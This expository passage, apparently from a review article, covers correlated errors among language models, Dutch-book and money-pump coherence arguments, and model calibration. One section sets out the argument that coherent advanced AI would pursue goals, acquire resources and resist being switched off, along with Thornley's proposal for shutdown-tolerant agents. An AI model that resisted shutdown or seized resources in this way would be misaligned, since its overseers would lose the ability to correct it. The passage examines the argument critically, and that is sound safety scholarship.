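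We may not be able to tell from a high similarity score which features two networks share. Both might place pictures of dogs close together because they detect dogs, or because they detect the grass and leads that often appear in such pictures, and the score could be equally high in either case.

Teleosemantics, a family of philosophical theories, holds that what a state represents depends on its function. On this view, the pattern means "dog" if its function is to help the person respond to dogs. Early versions tied functions to evolution, which would exclude neural networks, but the philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that learning from success and failure can also create functions. Landau and Keren therefore recommend studying how a network uses its internal states to perform tasks, as researchers in mechanistic interpretability do.

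Their objection is strongest against the claim that networks are discovering the structure of reality itself. Landau and Keren acknowledge a more modest reading, on which networks converge on a statistical model of whatever produces their data. The objection also doesn't affect uses that need only the shared structure, such as vec2vec, which can translate between text encoders whatever their vectors represent.

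### Agreement under each criterion

The table lists the criteria roughly from looser to stricter.

| What two networks would have to share | How far vision and language models agree | Does agreement grow with capability or size? |
|---|---|---|
| Broad neighbourhoods (nearest 1% of inputs) | Overlap of about 0.1, stable in larger collections | Yes for older language models, but it levels off for newer ones on reasoning benchmarks |
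| Close neighbours (nearest 10 of 15 million) | Overlap of 0.008 | No clear trend among a million images |
| Links of the spanning tree | More than chance, mostly through nearest neighbours | Yes overall, but not established for the other links |
| Ranking of all distances (RSA) | 51–58% of the agreement between vision models | The older trend doesn't extend to newer models |
| Distances up to a common scale (CKA) | More than chance, and 83–92% of the agreement between vision models | Disputed: it depends on the layers, the clipping and the correction |
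| Exact distances between related inputs | Little under a strict tolerance | The trend flattens as the tolerance tightens |

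## Do more capable models make the same mistakes?

Researchers can also compare models by their answers. This requires no access to internal representations, so it works for commercial models whose developers keep the weights secret. Wrong answers are the most informative, because two models that give the same right answer may both know it, but a shared wrong answer needs another explanation.

### Agreement beyond chance

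Accurate models often agree even if their errors are independent. Two such models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of questions. With 50% accuracy, they are both right on only 25%.

Goel and colleagues correct for this with chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). In a multiple-choice test, suppose each model picks an option at random according to its own probabilities. The observed agreement, *c*_obs, is the chance that both pick the same option, averaged over all questions. The agreement expected from independent models is

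*c*_exp = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) × *m*.

Here *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and *m* is the average of 1/(number of options − 1). The first term covers chance agreement on the right answer and the second covers chance agreement on a wrong one. Then

CAPA = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp),

which is 0 for independent models and at most 1.

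Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each, always with full confidence. Each gets 70 right, with both right on 60 and both wrong on 20. The expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.52. The table compares CAPA with error consistency, an older measure that checks only whether both models are right or both are wrong.

| Same wrong answer on | Observed agreement | CAPA | Error consistency |
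|---|---|---|---|
| 14 of the 20 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 5 of the 20 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.52 |

Only CAPA distinguishes models that make the same mistake from models that make different mistakes on the same question.

### Stronger models share more errors

Goel and colleagues sorted their 130 models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with the others in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made mistakes that were more alike. The trend held within individual subject areas and was stronger among instruction-tuned models.

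*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It also estimates how much a shared developer, a shared architecture and higher accuracy each add to this rate.

| | HuggingFace leaderboard | HELM leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 349 | 71 |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 42% | 60% |
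| Expected if models picked wrong options at random | 13% | 33% |
| Added by a shared developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added by a shared architecture | 7.6 points | no data |
| Added if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

More accurate models shared more errors, even when they had different developers and architectures. But random picking is a weak baseline for measuring shared errors, because some wrong options are more plausible than others.

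### Similar judges and different teachers

Developers increasingly use language models to grade other models' answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers to exam questions without seeing the answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, since more accurate models also tend to resemble a capable judge, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%.

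Differences between models can also help in training. In weak-to-strong training, a small model that has learned a task labels examples for a larger one, which often becomes more accurate than the small one. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger model's average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the small model's 79.2%. The larger model gained more on tasks where the two had been less alike at the start. The correlation between their initial similarity and the gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for their accuracy gap.

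A likely reason is that the small model has learned some things that the large one hasn't. Goel and colleagues looked at questions that the small model got right and the large model got wrong even after training on the correct labels. When the large model learned from the small one instead, it got 42% of these right. They did not change how similar any models were, so these results don't prove that similarity causes favouritism or limits learning.

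### The models of 2026

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested much newer models. Each model judged which of two responses was better, and a choice that differed from the dataset's label counted as an error. An error correlation of 0 means that knowing where one model errs doesn't help predict where another does.

| Judges | RewardBench: accuracy | RewardBench: error correlation | PKU-SafeRLHF: accuracy | PKU-SafeRLHF: error correlation |
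|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 65% | 0.29 |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 65% | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 71% | 0.60 |

On RewardBench, the correlation between models' errors rose with their accuracy. Leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as the Gemini models did with one another. But the correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07, so the errors the leading models shared were mostly different from the ones the weaker models made.

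In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that the errors of 15 recent models had an average correlation of 0.46 on a mix of easier benchmarks and 0.38 on a harder one. Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same company than between other models, at 0.53 against 0.46 on the easier mix and 0.40 against 0.38 on the harder benchmark.

By contrast, when *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) gave 12 models commonsense questions with misleading cues, the five pairs with the most similar failures all came from a cluster of weaker open-weight models. Claude Opus 4.7 was in all five of the least similar pairs. However, the study measured similarity by dividing the number of questions both models failed by the number at least one failed, without adjusting for accuracy. If one model fails 10 questions and another fails 60, this score can't exceed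 10/60, or 0.17, even if the weaker model fails all 10 questions that the stronger one fails.

### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

Two models can get the same questions wrong just because some questions are harder than others. Suppose both always get the easy half of a test right and independently get 60% of the hard half right. Each scores 80%, so if their errors were independent across the whole test, both would be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of questions. They are actually both wrong on 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8%, but the excess disappears when the baseline accounts for difficulty. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that the amount of excess agreement depends on the baseline and on which models and questions a study includes.

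*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that in one dataset, all 32 models disagreed with the human label on 38 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The paper notes that differences in difficulty between items could also cause this clustering.

Difficulty probably doesn't explain all of the similarity between models' mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty and found almost no change on RewardBench, where the average correlation between leading models went from 0.465 to 0.467. But they measured difficulty by the errors of the open-weight models, which is a poor guide to which questions are hard for the leading models if the two groups make different mistakes.

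In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for tempting wrong answers by estimating, for each question, how often other models that erred chose the same wrong answer. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs still shared more wrong answers than this baseline predicted, scoring about 0.14 on average, where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. But the baseline used each model's overall error rate, so questions that are hard for both models can still raise the score.

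Mistakes in the answer key can make models' errors look correlated, especially when the models are strong. Suppose 5% of the labels in a two-option test are wrong, and two models independently miss 4% of the questions. Each model scores about 91%, and the correlation between their recorded errors is 0.51, because when a label is wrong, both models usually answer correctly and are marked wrong. If the two models instead miss a third of the questions, the same labels produce a correlation of only 0.02.

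A modest number of bad labels could therefore produce much of the correlation between leading models on RewardBench. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of labels hardly changed their results, but they ran this check on the open-weight models, where one would expect little effect.

Some shared errors are real, at least among weaker models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates. Their errors on the same questions correlated at up to 0.83, or 0.69 after removing a common tendency that depended on the size of the true answer. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the answer key, but removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%.

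### Shared data or copying?

Models could also make the same errors because they were trained on the same text, but none of these studies varied the training text, so none tests this directly. The low correlation between the errors of leading and open-weight models is some evidence against this explanation, since both groups learned from web text. But a weak model may make so many other mistakes that the ones it shares with a strong model barely affect the correlation.

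Distillation within a company can't explain most of the similarity, because models from different companies are almost as alike as models from the same one. Copying between companies remains possible. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both models missed. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two. The agreement suggests a common origin, but this pair is far from typical.

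Post-training is another possible cause of shared mistakes. Hossain and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three open-weight models to judge responses, and the average correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. This kind of training alone therefore doesn't seem to make models err alike, though the leading developers train on a much larger scale.

### Forecasts of the same uncertain events

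Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events from the prediction platform Metaculus. The events had already been decided, but the prompts did not reveal the outcomes. Each model's error was its forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 after excluding the 27% of questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

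Spiro concludes that the three models behave almost like a single forecaster, because their errors are correlated. But much of that correlation comes from how error is calculated, since every model's forecast on a question is compared with the same outcome. When an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasters have a large error in the same direction.

Suppose every event has a true probability of 30%, and two forecasters' estimates scatter around it independently with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The outcome contributes a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to both forecasters' errors, and each forecaster's own misjudgement adds 0.1² = 0.01. The correlation between their errors is then

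0.21 / (0.21 + 0.01) = 0.95,

although their misjudgements have nothing in common. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore not evidence of a shared bias on its own.

Comparing the models with people doesn't solve this problem. Spiro cites a 2014 paper for a typical error correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but did not measure the correlation for people answering the same 568 questions or remove the effect of the shared outcome. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common bias.

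In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) compared models' forecasts directly. On 113 Metaculus questions, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar probabilities, which may partly reflect good judgement about the same evidence. Grok 4 and a version of gpt-oss-120b trained specifically for forecasting differed more from this group, although all five models had similar scores. Equally good forecasters can therefore still disagree, which makes them more useful in combination.

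### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

Many requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", have no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses per model to each of 100 such open-ended requests. They turned each response into a vector and measured similarity by the cosine between vectors, which is close to 1 for texts with similar content. The average similarity between two models' responses was 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" to describe a phone case. Jiang and colleagues concluded that different models converge on the same ideas.

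For comparison, *Artificial Hivemind* reported that randomly paired responses had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that such pairs usually answer different requests, while any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* also says that the figure is not a matched baseline.

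Schaeffer and colleagues built a stricter baseline from pairs of original responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

| Pairs of responses | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (sorted by a language model) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (sorted by clustering the vectors) | 0.72 | 32% |

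A similarity above 0.8, the threshold for convergence in this debate, doesn't show that two responses express the same idea. Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of pairs of responses from the same model exceeded it, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That share is still two to three times the stricter baseline, so some of the effect remains, but it is stronger evidence that models repeat themselves than that different models agree. The lowest average similarities between models, around 0.71, are about the same as those between responses that express different ideas.

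The metaphors themselves give more direct evidence of agreement. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from three companies for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river. The figure was 90.2% for responses from 43 of the original models. Only 3.3% of the responses from those 43 models compared time to a weaver, which the original paper had described as a second cluster.

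Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, and the river is among the oldest human metaphors for it. Nobody in this dispute has measured how varied people's answers to the same requests would be, so we don't know whether the models are more uniform than people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Some of the uniformity depends on the prompt. When the researchers asked for startling imagery or told the models to avoid the obvious choice, the share of classifiable responses that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%.

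### Can a reader still tell the models apart?

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek) had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. Among four sizes of the same model, Qwen-2.5, accuracy was 59.8%, against 25% for guessing. Shuffling the words of each response hardly reduced accuracy, so word choice alone carries much of the information that identifies the model.

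Newer models are still recognisable from their writing. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) trained a classifier on political analyses by models including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large. On new texts, its scores for these four ranged from 0.945 to a perfect 1. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) could also recognise distilled models and lightly adapted versions of the same base model. Paraphrasing the texts made identification harder, but a substantial signal remained.

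Models could share ideas and mistakes and still produce these results. A classifier needs only a few consistent habits of wording to tell models apart, and a model's wording habits may have nothing to do with the content of its answers. Similarly, a reader could tell two newspapers apart by their spelling even if both printed the same false story.

But some differences in text do go along with different mistakes. Tieman and Markou compared models' open-ended responses by compressing them together, since texts that share patterns compress better as a pair. They then removed the effect of character frequency. The model pairs that differed most by this measure had a shared-error score of 0.086 on the separate benchmarks, about half the 0.167 of the most similar pairs. Similarity of meaning, measured much as in *Artificial Hivemind*, did not predict which models would make the same mistakes.

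## Do Dutch-book arguments show that capable agents must become coherent?

An agent is incoherent if its probabilities or choices are inconsistent with one another, which can be checked without comparing it to another model or knowing the right answers. Several well-known arguments, including Dutch-book arguments, aim to show that such an agent will give up money, or something else it wants, for nothing. If capable agents avoid such losses, they should all come to meet the same standard of coherence. Since the late 2000s, AI safety researchers have argued over whether these arguments help predict how advanced AI will behave.

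### Betting on rain

Suppose Anna thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain. She therefore considers 0.60 euros a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 euro if it rains, and 0.50 euros a fair price for one that pays 1 euro if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells her both for 1.10 euros. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she gets 1 euro back and loses 10 cents whether or not it rains. If her probabilities had added up to 90%, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from her for 0.90 euros and collected 1 euro.

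In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved the general result that if someone's prices violate any law of probability, a bookmaker can build a Dutch book out of bets that the person considers fair. The laws are that no probability is negative, that a certainty has probability 1, and that the probability of one or other of two incompatible events is the sum of their probabilities.

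The violation can be harder to spot than Anna's. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a 2017 essay by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives an example that also works with the weather. Suppose Ben gives rain a probability of 60%, thunder a probability of 70% if it rains, and rain with thunder a probability of 20%. The last figure should be 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%. The table shows Ben's gains and losses, in euros, on three bets at his own prices.

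| Ben's bet | Dry | Rain only | Rain and thunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys "rain" for 0.60 | −0.60 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Buys "thunder if it rains" for 0.70, with a refund if it stays dry | 0 | −0.70 | +0.30 |
| Sells "rain and thunder" for 0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 | −0.80 |
| Total | −0.40 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Conversely, nobody can make a Dutch book against a person whose prices obey the laws of probability. By that person's own probabilities, any finite set of bets at fair prices has an average gain of zero, but a set that lost money in every outcome would have a negative average. Without this result the argument would be weak, because if bookmakers could exploit everyone, Anna would gain nothing by changing her probabilities.

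*The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) describes a related argument by the philosopher David Lewis, meant to show that an agent should plan to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule when it gets new evidence.

### Accuracy without bets

Anna can escape the bookmaker by refusing to bet. A parallel argument, which also goes back to de Finetti, uses inaccuracy instead of money. Each event's score is the squared difference between its stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). The scores are added up, and a lower total means the probabilities were more accurate.

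| Forecast | Total error if it rains | Total error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Anna: rain 60%, no rain 50% | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Coherent: rain 55%, no rain 45% | 0.405 | 0.605 |

The coherent forecast is slightly more accurate in both cases. In general, for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast is more accurate in every outcome, and no forecast is more accurate than a coherent one in every outcome. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce extended the argument to other measures of inaccuracy.

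The argument doesn't work for every measure of error, however. If we add up the errors without squaring them, Anna's total is 0.9 if it rains and 1.1 if it stays dry, and no coherent forecast improves on both. Defenders of the argument reply that this measure rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who thinks rain is 60% likely would minimize her expected error by announcing 100%.

### Preferences that run in a circle

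The corresponding argument about preferences is the money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes a professor in 1955 choosing among three contracts: full professor at 5,000 dollars, associate professor at 5,500 and assistant professor at 6,000. The professor prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each step up in rank lowers the pay only slightly. But the professor prefers assistant to full, because it pays much more. A dean who charges 20 dollars for every swap can move the professor from full to assistant, then to associate, then back to full. The professor ends up with the original contract and 60 dollars less, and the dean can start again.

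A professor who knew the dean's plan would avoid this by stopping at the assistant post. Swapping again would lead back to the full professorship at a cost, and the professor prefers the assistant post to that outcome.

Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dean first asks for 20 dollars to let the professor keep the full professorship with no further offers. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer a free swap to the associate post and, if the professor refuses that too, a free swap to the assistant post. The professor reasons backwards from the last offer, where they would choose the assistant post over the full one. The middle offer is therefore a choice between associate and assistant, and the professor would choose associate. So refusing to pay means becoming an associate professor, and the professor would rather lose 20 dollars. Foresight now leads the professor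 to pay for a post they already hold.

### The axioms of expected utility

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy four axioms exactly when, for some utility function, the agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

| Axiom | What it requires | Example of a violation |
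|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | Being unable to rank two very different careers |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | The professor's circle |
| Independence | If A is better than B, then a chance of A is better than the same chance of B, with everything else equal | The Allais paradox |
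| Continuity | If A is better than B and B than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse | Refusing any risk of death, however small, to gain a euro |

In Yudkowsky's version of the Allais paradox, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first preference implies that *u*(1 million) is greater than 0.9 × *u*(5 million). The second implies that 0.45 × *u*(5 million) is greater than 0.5 × *u*(1 million). Doubling both sides gives the opposite of the first result, so no utility function fits both choices.

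Yudkowsky also describes how to profit from them. A coin toss decides whether a player gets nothing or plays for a prize. A switch determines the prize and starts at the certain million. Before the toss, the player faces the second pair of gambles, and so pays a penny to move the switch to the 90% chance of 5 million. If the player wins the toss, they face the first pair and pay another penny to move the switch back.

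A player who expects to switch back can save both pennies by not switching at all, much as the professor could see through the dean's first scheme. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) argues more generally that an agent can give up independence without becoming exploitable. Gustafsson disagrees. He finds the money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence compelling, but for continuity he finds only an argument that is almost a money pump.

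### The argument about advanced AI

A strategy is dominated if the agent could have chosen another that is better in some respect it cares about and worse in none. In these terms, the argument from coherence to advanced AI runs as follows:

1. Unless an agent behaves as if it maximised expected utility, it will sometimes choose a dominated strategy.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not choose dominated strategies.
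3. Therefore, sufficiently advanced AI systems will behave as if they maximised expected utility.

Many authors go on to conclude that such systems will pursue goals, acquire resources and resist attempts to switch them off.

Yudkowsky defends a cautious version of the argument. He accepts that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation, and that the theorems do not determine what an agent should value. But he argues that if an AI is much more capable than people, they will not be able to find its remaining mistakes, so it will look coherent to them. He calls expected utility the obvious interim answer to what such a system would look like, because so many different arguments lead to it.

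He points to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for the details of premise 1. Roughly, the theorem states that if no other strategy dominates an agent's strategy, then that strategy maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities.

Wald's theorem also requires that the agent be able to randomise. Suppose an agent can bet 1 dollar on either side of a coin and get 3 dollars back if it wins, for a gain of 2, or can decline. Neither bet dominates declining, because each can lose. Yet no probability of heads makes declining the best choice. At 50%, either bet gains 0.50 dollars on average, and at any other probability one of them gains more. If the agent can pick a side at random, it gains 0.50 dollars on average however the coin lands, so this strategy dominates declining.

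### Thornley's objection

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that no theorem establishes premise 1. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes the four axioms and does not involve dominated strategies. De Finetti's theorem concerns sure losses, but it constrains probabilities, not preferences. Wald's theorem applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

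The weak point of these arguments is completeness, the assumption that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Suppose Maria prefers neither a job in Lisbon nor a job in Oslo. If she were indifferent, an extra 100 euros for Lisbon would make her prefer it. If it doesn't, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent her preferences.

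There is a money pump for Maria too. She starts with the Lisbon offer that includes the extra 100 euros and swaps it for Oslo, which she doesn't consider worse. She then swaps Oslo for Lisbon without the extra money, which she doesn't consider worse than Oslo, and has lost 100 euros. But her preferences didn't force her to make both swaps, and Thornley gives a policy that prevents the loss, which is never to choose an option that is strictly worse than one turned down earlier. Under this policy, Maria would keep the Oslo offer after the first swap. The policy never makes her act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers.

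Yudkowsky replied that an exploiter can swap the agent's goods in whichever direction completes the money pump, since an agent with no preference won't object. This doesn't answer Thornley, because an agent that follows the policy refuses the damaging swap.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed that the theorems assume completeness but considered this the kind of detail authors often omit when they put mathematics into plain English. He noted that one can still prove that an agent must avoid circular preferences to prevent others from pumping money out of it. Thornley answered that the argument can't assume complete preferences because they are part of what it was supposed to establish.

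Gustafsson's book, published before Thornley's objection, contains a more serious challenge. The challenge assumes that a choice should depend only on the options that are still open, so once the better Lisbon offer has gone, it gives Maria no reason to refuse the worse one. Gustafsson shows that an agent who accepts this principle and guards against its own later choices will pay at the start of a longer series of offers to keep something it already has. Thornley's policy violates the principle because it makes choices depend on past options.

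Philosophers dispute whether looking back is irrational, but this matters less for premise 2, which predicts what AI systems will do. A system that keeps a record of the options it has turned down could easily follow Thornley's policy. His objection therefore succeeds against the claim that a theorem rules out such systems, but it does not show that developers will build them. Thornley accepts that ordinary training might produce expected utility maximisers for other reasons. He hopes that deliberately training agents to have incomplete preferences could make them willing to let people shut them down.

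Critics also point out that the policy gradually fills in the gaps in an agent's preferences. Once Maria has given up the better Lisbon offer for Oslo, she acts as if she ranked Oslo above the worse Lisbon offer. After enough choices, she may look like someone who picked a utility function at random and kept to it. Some critics add that when chance decides which offers arrive, an agent has to fill in its gaps beforehand or risk following a dominated strategy. Thornley replies that even an agent with complete preferences can have bad luck and end up with less than another choice would have brought. If the critics are right, agents like Maria would become more coherent with experience, but two copies of the same agent could end up with different preferences.

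### Does everything maximise something?

Shah's own objection concerns what follows from the conclusion. If we know only that an AI maximises some utility function, we can't predict what it will do or infer that it has goals in the ordinary sense, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises its utility perfectly if we assign utility 1 to each movement it would make given everything that has happened so far, and 0 to any other movement.

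The trick depends on assigning utility to whole histories. Paying to return to the original contract is a waste if the professor cares only about contracts and money, but not if the professor enjoys haggling with the dean. Similarly, travellers who pay to fly to Paris and then pay to fly home haven't wasted their money, because they wanted the trip.

We therefore can't predict anything from coherence arguments without an assumption about what an agent wants. For many systems, this assumption is easy to make. For example, a trading program that keeps losing money on circular trades is failing at its job. Shah agrees that the theorems are informative once someone has specified the relevant resources. He objects to inferring that an agent is dangerous from its intelligence and coherence alone.

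### Coherence as a pressure

Grace (2021) replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that Shah's argument is about what is logically possible, whereas predictions depend on what is probable. Coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling anything out.

Grace also distinguishes behaviour that an observer could describe as coherent from an agent that is internally coherent. Suppose an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for 5 dollars a week, upgrades to a 7-dollar membership that adds morning classes, and then takes a 1-dollar discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays 6 dollars for no more than the original 5-dollar membership offered. An observer could still describe this as coherent, because the program might have wanted exactly this sequence. But if the program actually wants to save the user money and get a good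 membership, and weighs these aims differently each time, it has a reason to change.

According to Grace, pressure toward coherence can act in three ways. An agent may correct its own preferences, its developers or its training may correct them, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. Grace expects this pressure to make behaviour more goal-directed, because an agent that works for an aim one day and against it the next achieves less than one that pursues it consistently.

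The strength of this pressure is unknown. Grace notes that people still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, though machines that can rewrite themselves might change much faster. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists four conditions for an agent to correct itself. The agent must be able to detect the incoherence, face a realistic chance of losses large enough to matter, see those losses as a reason to become coherent, and be able to change its preferences.

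### When does incoherence cost anything?

Dutch books and money pumps need an exploiter who knows the victim's probabilities or preferences, and a victim who keeps accepting offers. Gustafsson doesn't see this as a problem for his account of what rationality requires, because he holds that an agent's rationality can't depend on whether it happens to meet an exploiter. But these conditions matter for predicting whether capable agents will become coherent. A shopping agent that deals with thousands of sellers gives them many chances to find its inconsistencies, while a program that summarises documents may never receive an offer that exposes any.

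Incoherent choices can also waste resources when nobody exploits them. Yudkowsky gives the example of a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. A liver transplant costs 1 million dollars and saves one life, while hygiene training for nurses costs 10,000 dollars and saves a hundred. An administrator who buys the transplant instead of the training spends 990,000 dollars more and saves 99 fewer lives. Unless the administrator puts roughly the same price on a life in every decision, moving money from one purchase to another would save more people.

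This is the best reason to expect training to make agents more coherent, since training that rewards results will penalise waste. But it penalises only the waste that affects the reward. An agent trained to write software may learn to budget its computing time consistently and still have circular preferences about holidays.

Removing every inconsistency would also take an infeasible amount of computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that some versions of the probability laws require certainty only about truths of propositional logic, such as "it will rain or it won't", while others require it about all necessary truths. Under the strictest version, an agent that assigns a 10% probability to a remote digit of π being 7 is incoherent, although 10% is a sensible estimate for anyone who hasn't calculated the digit. Even the weakest version is hard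 to satisfy, because a hundred yes-or-no questions have about 10³⁰ possible combinations of answers, and no known method can quickly check the consistency of every set of probabilities about logically connected statements.

A capable agent with limited computing power should therefore leave some inconsistencies alone, because the effort of finding them would outweigh the losses they cause. Yudkowsky replies that people won't be able to see these inconsistencies either. That is plausible when they are hard to find, but less convincing when they are easy to find and the losses are too small to justify fixing them.

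### Coherent agents can disagree about almost everything

Even if every capable agent became perfectly coherent, they could still have different priors. By de Finetti's theorem, Anna's probabilities for rain and no rain must add up to 100% to be coherent, but they could be 55% and 45%, or 1% and 99%. Similarly, two coherent learners can start with opposite odds on green and grue emeralds, and whether shared evidence later brings their probabilities together depends on the conditions of the merging theorem.

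Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy either. If it rains, a coherent forecaster who gave rain a 1% chance has a squared error of 1.96, nearly five times Anna's 0.41.

Some philosophers defend further requirements that would narrow the choice of probabilities. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* discusses one of these, the Principal Principle, under which an agent that knows the objective chance of an event should adopt it as its own probability. Two agents that know a die is fair would then both assign a probability of 1/6 to rolling a six. But for most questions, such as who will win an election in ten years, nobody knows the objective chance, or even whether there is one.

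Coherence leaves the choice of utility function just as open. Three pizza toppings can be strictly ranked in six ways, all of them coherent, and ten toppings can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways. An agent that wants to cure diseases and one that wants to cover the Earth in solar panels can both satisfy every axiom.

Pressure towards coherence may even preserve such differences. Grace expects agents that correct their inconsistencies to end up close to where they started, only less conflicted. Suppose Anna assigns 60% to rain and 50% to no rain, while Carl assigns 20% and 90%. The smallest corrections that make them coherent move Anna to 55% and 45%, and Carl to 15% and 85%. Neither is now vulnerable to a Dutch book, but their probabilities of rain still differ by 40 percentage points.

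## Are more capable models better calibrated and more coherent in their probabilities?

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as its probabilities imply, so that events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. It is coherent if its probabilities are consistent with one another, whether or not they match what happens. Researchers have measured both in language models and found that stronger models sometimes do better, but that how developers train a model and how users question it often matter more.

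### Two calibrated forecasters can disagree every day

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, compute it by sorting forecasts into ten bins, from 0–10% to 90–100%:

ECE = Σ_*b* (*n_b* / *N*) × |*p_b* − *y_b*|.

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *n_b* is the number in bin *b*, *p_b* is their average probability, and *y_b* is the share of those events that happened. Suppose a forecaster gives half of all events a probability of 80% and the other half 20%. If 70% of the first group and 20% of the second happen, the gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the ECE is 0.05.

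The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose it rains on 50 days out of 100, and three people forecast each day's weather.

| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
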